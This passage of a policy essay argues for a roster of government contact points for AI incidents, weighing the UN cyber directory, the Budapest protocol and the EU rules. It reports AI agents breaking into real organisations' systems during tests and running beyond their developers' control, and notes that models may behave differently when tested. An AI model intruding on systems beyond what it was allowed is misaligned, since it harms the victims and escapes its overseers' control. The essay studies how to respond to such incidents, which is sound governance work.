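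Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* adds that the models involved included a prototype meant only for internal use, so outsiders had little chance of recognising its behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Such investigations are valuable but come far too late to help a duty officer.

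On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest break-in became public three to four months after it happened. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

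Google disclosed its incident in September after a similar delay. During a cybersecurity test in May, one of its Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's tests had begun a month earlier.

It isn't clear when Anthropic or Google told the organisations affected, or whether any government heard before the public did. The publication dates don't settle this, because a company may have warned a victim privately long before. But the two OpenAI cases show that warnings need to go both ways between AI companies and victims. Hugging Face needed to find out whose agents had attacked it, while Services Australia needed someone to tell it that it had been attacked.

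### How others have tried to reach companies

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, would let authorities in one country bypass the slow route between governments and send an order directly to a service provider in another. The order would cover only subscriber information, such as an account holder's name. If the provider did not comply within 30 days, the authorities could ask its government to enforce the order. Such an order could identify a customer who had misused a model, but when the agent belongs to the company itself, there is no subscriber to identify.

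Another part of the protocol fits the hospital case better. When there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, the 24/7 police contacts can seek stored data from a company without a formal request for legal assistance. But the protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and only Serbia and Japan ratified it in its first three years, so there is no record of how well this works. The EU's separate e-Evidence Regulation, due to apply from August 2026, gives providers eight hours to answer an emergency order.

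The protocol also shows what governments want in return for allowing direct contact with companies. A state can require a copy of every order that foreign authorities send to companies on its territory, or it can opt out of direct orders altogether.

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a simpler duty on online intermediaries such as hosting services, platforms and search engines. They must publish an electronic contact point for the authorities, and those based outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative inside it. The Act does not require anyone to answer at night or understand the technology. There seem to be no public figures on how well the contacts respond. An AI developer's internal test agent would fall outside these rules.

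Another rule in the same Act could be worth copying. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must promptly inform the police in the member state concerned. If it can't tell which state that is, it can inform the police where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency. A developer that finds traces of its agent on an unidentified server also can't tell which country to inform, so a default recipient would remove one excuse for waiting.

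Technology companies have some experience of responding quickly together. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, created a crisis protocol after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Under the protocol, when an attacker streams violence, members share digital fingerprints of the video so that each can block copies. The forum first activated the protocol in October 2019, after an attack in Halle, Germany.

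It used the protocol again in May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York. The platform Twitch stopped the livestream within two minutes, but a copy on another site still received more than three million views. The protocol is quick because the members exchange video fingerprints, which are small, reveal no secrets and can be sent without admitting fault. An AI company could almost as easily share the network addresses its runaway agent is using, but it would have to admit that the agent was its own.

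In January 2025 the US cyber agency CISA published an AI playbook that explains what companies can voluntarily send it about AI-related cyber incidents and how it uses and shares the information. Officials and companies had already rehearsed such incidents in two exercises. Much of the legal protection for companies that share information comes from a 2015 law, which lapsed in October 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. CISA does not seem to have published figures on how often companies use the playbook, and accounts of the Medicare breach do not mention it.

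The Frontier Model Forum has a channel through which AI companies share information about threats. *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, calls the mechanism "first-of-its-kind", but this is the forum's praise of its own work, and outsiders have no figures with which to check it. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the channel leaves out xAI and all Chinese developers. It could still help after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because all six members could be asked in one message whether the agents were theirs.

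### Fear of liability

A company that reports its own agent provides evidence against itself. OpenAI has faced few legal consequences in Australia so far. HeadTopics reports that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, though Albanese avoided a direct answer when reporters asked him about this.

The next company may face harsher treatment. The rapid review suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable because he thinks fines hardly hurt such wealthy firms. Both ideas might make companies more careful, but they would also give their lawyers more reason to delay the first message.

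Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding them to cover AI companies' disclosures, and the rapid review recommended that the government explore something similar. Piper Alderman points out that the November announcement did not mention such protections.

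Such protections seem sensible for the first few days, when speed matters most. They need not give the company immunity, because prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained by other means. They should also depend on prompt notice, so a company that waits 29 days does not benefit.

But the protection may not apply abroad. If A's contact point forwards a company's notice to B, A's law can't stop prosecutors in B from using it. B could promise beforehand not to use a first notice as evidence, much as states can already attach conditions to information they volunteer under the Budapest Convention. B's government would find that promise very hard to keep if patients had died.

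Trade secrets should be a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's five-paragraph email told Services Australia what the model had done without revealing anything about how the company had trained it. Piper Alderman expects the dispute over commercially sensitive information to be about independent evaluation of models, for which outsiders want much deeper access.

### Where should the companies go?

AI companies could join the roster as contacts themselves. B's official would then call the company's night desk directly and reach someone who can end the job, which is the fastest arrangement when B knows whose agent it is. But the company would have to check that the caller really worked for B's government, because an attacker could use a fake request to get a model shut down. The company also couldn't promise that A's government had nothing to do with the intrusion.

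Governments are unlikely to accept companies on a UN roster. States were already wary of private-sector contacts in the cyber directory. In 2022 several of them, above all Russia, objected to about thirty organisations, including Microsoft, which kept them out of the formal sessions of the UN's cyber talks. This reluctance is partly understandable, since a government may not want a foreign company to receive the same warnings as other states, especially about weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

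Individual states can instead make their own agreements with companies. Anthropic, which opened an office in Singapore in October, signed an agreement with the government there covering incident response as well as testing. But Singapore is a rich country where AI companies want to do business, and a state like Tuvalu would probably struggle to get the same attention from even one of them.

The roster could also list only governments, with each national contact keeping a private list of night numbers for the companies on its territory. This avoids the quarrel at the UN, and A's contact can use whatever legal powers it has to get an answer. It also works better when nobody knows whose agent is responsible, because A's contact can ask all the major developers at once. Hugging Face might have had its answer before 20 July if someone had been able to do this. But B depends on A, and a hostile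 government could fail to pass on the question or censor the company's reply.

Under another arrangement, the company would notify the victim directly and send a copy to the victim's national contact point. In the Medicare case, a copy to the Australian Signals Directorate would have let it start work on 10 September instead of 15 September. The contact point could also help a small organisation that doesn't read the notice or doesn't know what to do with it.

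Some countries already have offices that can find the right person to notify at an affected organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute advises organisations to register with the national cyber centre's Early Warning service, according to Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*. A developer that had only a hospital's network address could send its notice to the cyber centre, which may already have the name and telephone number of the hospital's security officer.

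Direct notice may cause legal trouble in some countries. China's rules on network product vulnerabilities restrict companies from sharing undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreigners other than the product's maker. A cautious Chinese developer might therefore ask its government before writing to a hospital abroad. Beijing and Washington would probably find the arrangement easier to accept if the company also sent a copy to its home government, provided that it did not have to wait for permission.

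Direct notice from the company, with a copy to the national contact, suits incidents that the company discovers, while going through the national contact suits those that the victim discovers. A country can have both at little extra cost, since the same office can receive the copies and keep the companies' phone numbers. Adding companies to the roster would save one phone call, which does not seem worth a long dispute at the UN.

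### Models that no company can recall

All three arrangements depend on a company being able to stop its model, but some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These developers have no logs from the copies and can't switch them off. They can explain how the model tends to behave and perhaps how to recognise it, but they may know nothing about the incident.

For these models, the more useful contact is whoever owns the machines. The operator of the data centre in A can disconnect a server without knowing which model is running on it, and can usually say who rented the server. A's contact point would therefore need phone numbers that are answered at night for cloud and hosting companies as well as AI developers.

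If the customer then rents another server in a third country, B will have to start again with a different contact point. And if a gang runs the model on its own computers, there may be no company to call. The hospital would have to block the traffic itself, and a contact point could at most pass on the developer's advice on what to look for.

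## What would a roster for AI incidents need in order to work?

A roster for AI incidents would need a steady supply of facts from AI companies, and somebody on duty in the few countries where those companies are based. It could probably be part of the UN cyber directory, which already has contacts from 125 states. Adding AI expertise to that directory would be less work for small governments than maintaining contacts in a second one. Several bodies have proposed wider cooperation on AI, but none seems to have produced a list of people to call outside working hours.

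### How AI incidents differ from cyber incidents

Many people can usually see part of an ordinary cyberattack. The malicious code stays on victims' computers, security firms compare samples, and a CERT in one country can recognise an attack that a CERT in another has described. An AI agent may leave its victim with little more than traffic records and damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. It adds that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

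Gomez and colleagues say that raising the alarm before anyone has confirmed harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The last condition fits the hospital case exactly, and a contact point is useful largely because it can put the company and the hospital in touch.

The remedy is different too. When somebody finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker issues a patch, and everyone who receives the warning can install it. Part of an AI incident can be handled this way, and Services Australia could deal with its own portal once it knew about the weakness. But only the developer can retrain the model, restrict it or end the job. A cyber contact can therefore do a lot of good by forwarding one message to everybody, whereas an AI contact more often has to get one particular company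 to act. This can also be an advantage, because a developer that runs every copy of its agent on its own servers can stop them all at once, which nobody can do with a computer worm.

A warning about an AI agent's methods goes out of date sooner than one about a computer worm, because the agent can try another method when a defender blocks the first. AI incidents don't necessarily spread faster, since worms have crossed the world in hours. If a contact had taken the full 24 hours allowed in the UN directory's ping tests, a third of the three-day attack on Hugging Face could have passed before the contact confirmed receipt.

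Outsiders will find it harder to judge the intent behind an attack when an AI carries it out than when a human does, because the AI may have acted without anyone intending an attack. Access to the developer's logs may make intent easier to judge, since the logs can contain a full record of the AI's instructions, and investigators rarely get such a full record of a human hacker's orders. A government would still have to decide whether to believe the logs.

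For a roster, the most important difference between AI incidents and cyberattacks is geographical. A cyberattack can start almost anywhere, but most frontier developers are in the United States or China, with a few elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. If five states hosted all of them, only 950 of the 18,528 possible pairs of UN members, about 5 per cent, would include a host state, and most urgent AI messages would pass between the states in those pairs. Few states would need an engineer on call, and the others would mainly need to know how to reach one. This reasoning does not apply to models that anyone can download.

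### Who has proposed a roster of many states?

Hungary has come closest to proposing a roster for AI incidents. It called for a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of its model in an October 2026 paper, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, a Romanian report that relays Politico. Hungary also wanted a team of independent evaluators vetted in advance by governments. Finland and Estonia separately asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents. There seems to be no public account of which offices would staff Hungary's network.

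EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November and agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate an international agreement on AI safety, UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported. The network remains a proposal. Fifteen months after the deadline, six member states, including Hungary, had not chosen a national authority under the AI Act, and ten others had made only a provisional choice, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am.

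Government AI institutes already have an international network, and their staff would understand a technical message about a model. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the first members as the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, but not China. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes that members decide which kinds of information to share and build ways to share it. Under its proposal, only countries with established institutes would have full decision-making powers. Others could join as associates with access to some shared resources, or as observers.

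The network has since moved towards measurement and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together and published areas of agreement on automated evaluation, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. Engineers who have run tests together would probably find it easier to call each other in an emergency, but there is no public sign that the institutes have agreed to answer such calls at night.

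The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state but is further from being a contact network. Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the letter inviting states to attend, describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. The Dialogue's joint secretariat consists of the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office. These bodies could host a roster if states asked them to, but the letter does not assign them that task.

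Ten days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, the chair's statement from the accompanying conference called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". It is too early to say whether the new organisation will run any of these.

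In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The registry could help identify patterns after incidents, but it would not give the hospital anyone to call.

Emergency planning for loss of control has produced papers rather than offices. Somani and colleagues want developers, AI institutes and government departments to coordinate across borders, and want developers to rehearse how they would raise an alarm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches types of incident to proportionate responses, but acknowledges two large omissions, detection and international coordination, which are the parts a contact point would need most.

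There seems to be no public list of contacts for military AI covering many states, and no detailed plan for one. The World Internet Conference left military uses out of its study, and Godek and Elmgren would leave physical military systems to existing defence channels. Defence ministries would presumably supply the contacts for any military list. If the official in B asks whether an agent belongs to A's armed forces, A's civilian contact may not know or may not be allowed to say.

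### Extend the cyber directory or build a new one?

One argument for extending the UN directory is that it would create less work for the people who maintain the contacts than a separate AI roster would. Vanuatu has asked that states use the same contacts across channels where they can, and the African Group wants links between regional contact networks and the global directory, according to the United Nations transcript. A separate roster would need its own nominations, passwords, reminders and ping tests, as well as funding. Only four of the ten older directories that Dominioni studied had a dedicated budget, and three of those four depended on voluntary contributions.

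A second list also forces the caller to choose between directories. The official in B does not know whether a criminal or an AI agent is in the hospital's network, so if cyber incidents went to one directory and AI incidents to another, the official would not know which to use.

EU governments have taken a similar view of how organisations should report to authorities. In October 2026 their ministers backed a single entry point in each country for reporting cyber and data incidents under several laws, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. ENISA would maintain an information point at EU level. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, so the plan may change.

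The argument for a new roster is that cyber contacts may not understand AI. In the Medicare case, the security team handled the breach for days without involving Australia's AI Safety Institute. Some serious AI incidents also involve no intrusion, for example when a model helps someone make a pathogen. A CERT could take a call about such an incident, but its staff might not know what to ask.

However, few governments have enough AI specialists to staff a separate desk. The EU's AI Office is one of the better-equipped bodies, and its safety unit has just over 40 people. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This suggests that AI safety and cybersecurity are closer than they sound, and that CERT staff could realistically be trained to recognise an AI incident. Chatham House,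 a London think tank, likewise recommends using existing technical networks in an AI crisis, because their members already know each other and meet regularly.

Extending the directory looks like the better choice for most states. The host states should add AI specialists who can take over a call once the cyber contact has answered it. A government can begin without a UN decision by ordering its CERT to bring in its AI institute whenever a caller mentions an AI system. Formally adding an AI field to the directory could take years, given existing disputes over the directory's purpose.

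A new roster would make more sense if those disputes stopped the directory from developing at all. A group of willing host states could then start a small one, though it would be much less useful without China. Karson and Koh want to start with only the United States and China to keep it simple, but a victim in a third country would still need a way to reach the contact points.

### Where does a warning get lost?

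Suppose a company discovers that its agent has got into a foreign network. The company reports this to its own government with probability 0.5. The national contact passes the report on with probability 0.8, the foreign contact answers with probability 0.8, and someone there can act with probability 0.7. If these steps are independent, the probability that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 22 per cent. All four figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI incidents.

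| Change to the example | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 22% |
| The foreign contact always answers | 28% |
| The national contact always passes the report on | 28% |
| Someone abroad can always act | 32% |
| The company reports with probability 0.9 | 40% |
| All three later steps are perfect, but company reporting stays at 0.5 | 50% |

With these figures, a perfect answering rate by governments adds about six percentage points, while better company reporting adds about 18. Companies never send half of all warnings, and a better answering rate does not help with those.

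The ranking of improvements depends on the starting probabilities. The steps' probabilities multiply, so improving one step multiplies the chain's chance of success by the ratio of that step's new probability to its old one. Raising reporting from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the result by 1.8, and raising answering from 0.8 to 1 multiplies it by 1.25. If foreign contacts answered less than about 56 per cent of the time, perfect answering would become the bigger improvement. That is quite possible, since only 42 per cent of nuclear contact points confirmed the IAEA's test message in 2024. With that figure in the example, the chain succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Better reporting would raise this to 21 per cent, and perfect answering to 28 per cent.

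The order would also reverse if companies already reported more than 72 per cent of incidents, or if a new law raised reporting from 50 to only 60 per cent.

More importantly, the example assumes the company finds the incident first. In the hospital case B calls A, so the first two steps do not apply. With the same figures for answering and acting, B's call succeeds 56 per cent of the time. Perfect answering would raise this to 70 per cent, while a reporting law might not raise it at all. If victims made the first call in more than about 47 per cent of all incidents, better answering would again be the more valuable improvement overall.

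Cost could also change the choice. In the original example, better reporting gains about three times as much as perfect answering. Fixing answering would still be better value for money if it cost governments less than about 30 per cent as much as improving reporting, and a year of ping tests is certainly cheaper than passing and enforcing a law.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because a government that makes companies report is probably more willing to pass reports on. Suppose that half of all incidents start in careful countries, where companies report with probability 0.8 and the contact always passes the report on. The other half start in careless countries, where companies report with probability 0.2 and the contact passes the report on with probability 0.6. The averages are the same as before, but the chain now succeeds 26 per cent of the time. It succeeds for 45 per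 cent of incidents in careful countries and 7 per cent in careless ones.

There is some evidence that reporting is the weak step. As of August 2026, only about a quarter of the 24 countries assessed by the World Internet Conference had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference judged countries from public documents, so it may have missed arrangements that governments keep quiet and may have credited some that exist only on paper. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

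The United States has so far relied on persuasion. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are a decent plan, but companies can ignore them.

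### A short specification

**Staffing.** Every state should keep its existing diplomatic and technical contacts in the cyber directory. Each host state should also have someone on call at all hours who can read a model's logs, and should keep a list of out-of-hours phone numbers for developers and data centres. This puts the scarce specialists where the models are, so states such as Tuvalu and Vanuatu would not need to find one.

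**Authority.** The duty officer should be able to send a short factual notice without clearance from another ministry, because seeking clearance can delay a warning, as the health focal points found. In host states, the officer should also have the power to make a company keep its logs and answer basic questions. The officer does not need the power to shut a model down, as long as a regulator or the company's night staff can do it.

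**Triggers.** Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should lead to an emergency response. A host state should notify others as soon as it learns that model weights have been stolen, or that a model is outside its developer's control and may reach foreign systems. It should not wait for proof of harm, which may come too late. Any state should be free to call when it suspects an AI system is causing serious harm, without having to prove that AI is involved.

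Numerical limits could cover the remaining cases, but they are hard to set. *Incident reporting*, a policy memo on a personal website, proposes that governments notify each other through existing contacts within 48 hours. Its triggers include losses above $200,000 and a disruption of critical infrastructure that lasts more than an hour. The loss trigger would probably catch a great many ordinary business failures. The hospital case would meet the disruption trigger if the pharmacy system counts as critical infrastructure, but 48 hours is too long to wait when an agent is still running.

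At the other extreme, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. This definition is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with California's definition of catastrophic risk, so Chinese and American officials might agree on it fairly easily. But a roster used only after dozens of deaths would give little warning.

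**Message template.** The first message should fit on a phone screen and state what the sender has seen and when, the network addresses involved, whether the activity is continuing, what the sender wants, and a number to call back. A reference number would prevent the kind of confusion Germany described. Details of the model and the cause can follow, because B will not have them and A may need days to get them. Before acting, the recipient should call the sender back on the number in the directory, in case the message is forged.

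**Exercises.** At least one exercise a year should begin without warning at a weekend and include a developer and a victim as well as the listed contacts. In the Western Pacific's radiological exercise, many health contacts never involved the rest of their own government, so rehearsing between contact points alone would miss much of the problem. Political tension need not prevent joint exercises. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the year's agent incidents, describes how Israeli and Jordanian responders practised for an earthquake together and developed a joint procedure. It recommends that laboratories, cloud providers and regulators likewise agree on what counts as an incident, what evidence to preserve and who may examine it.

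**Published results.** The secretariat should publish how many contacts answered within one hour and within 24 hours, by telephone as well as email. It should also publish how many real requests members sent and how long the first reply took. Results for individual states could go to members only. Without these figures, members cannot know whether the response rate is around 22 per cent or higher.

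### Would a roster give false comfort?

The strongest argument against any roster is that it could reassure governments while doing little to protect them. Ministers can announce a list quickly, and might then put off a reporting law that companies dislike. Hospitals might spend less on monitoring their own networks because they expect somebody to warn them. Chatham House (2026) argues that better summits and clearer principles cannot fix the underlying problem, which is that the leading countries put national advantage first while public institutions lack technical capacity and enforcement power. A roster would not fix this either, and the ruthenium cloud showed that even a treaty cannot make a government share information it is determined to withhold.

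The objection is serious, but hospitals' vigilance would have to fall quite a lot before a roster did net harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hospitals detect 40 per cent of AI intrusions themselves in time to limit the damage, and that the roster gives a useful warning for 22 per cent of the rest. Together they catch about 53 per cent. Hospitals' own detection would have to fall from 40 to below about 23 per cent before patients were worse off than with no roster. With a weaker roster, a much smaller fall would do harm. If it warned of only 5 per cent of the missed intrusions, patients would be worse off once hospitals' own detection fell below about 37 per cent.

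A weak roster is dangerous when everyone believes it works, and publishing test results is the best protection against this. If the results showed that half the calls went unanswered, a minister would find it hard to present the network as a success. Governments could also agree that the roster lapses after three years unless members review the results and vote to renew it.

Waiting for a better moment is also risky. Chatham House expects that a crisis may finally open a narrow chance for agreement, as Chernobyl did for the nuclear convention. If something similar happens with AI, diplomats will probably turn to whatever design is already available, so it would help to have tested it beforehand.
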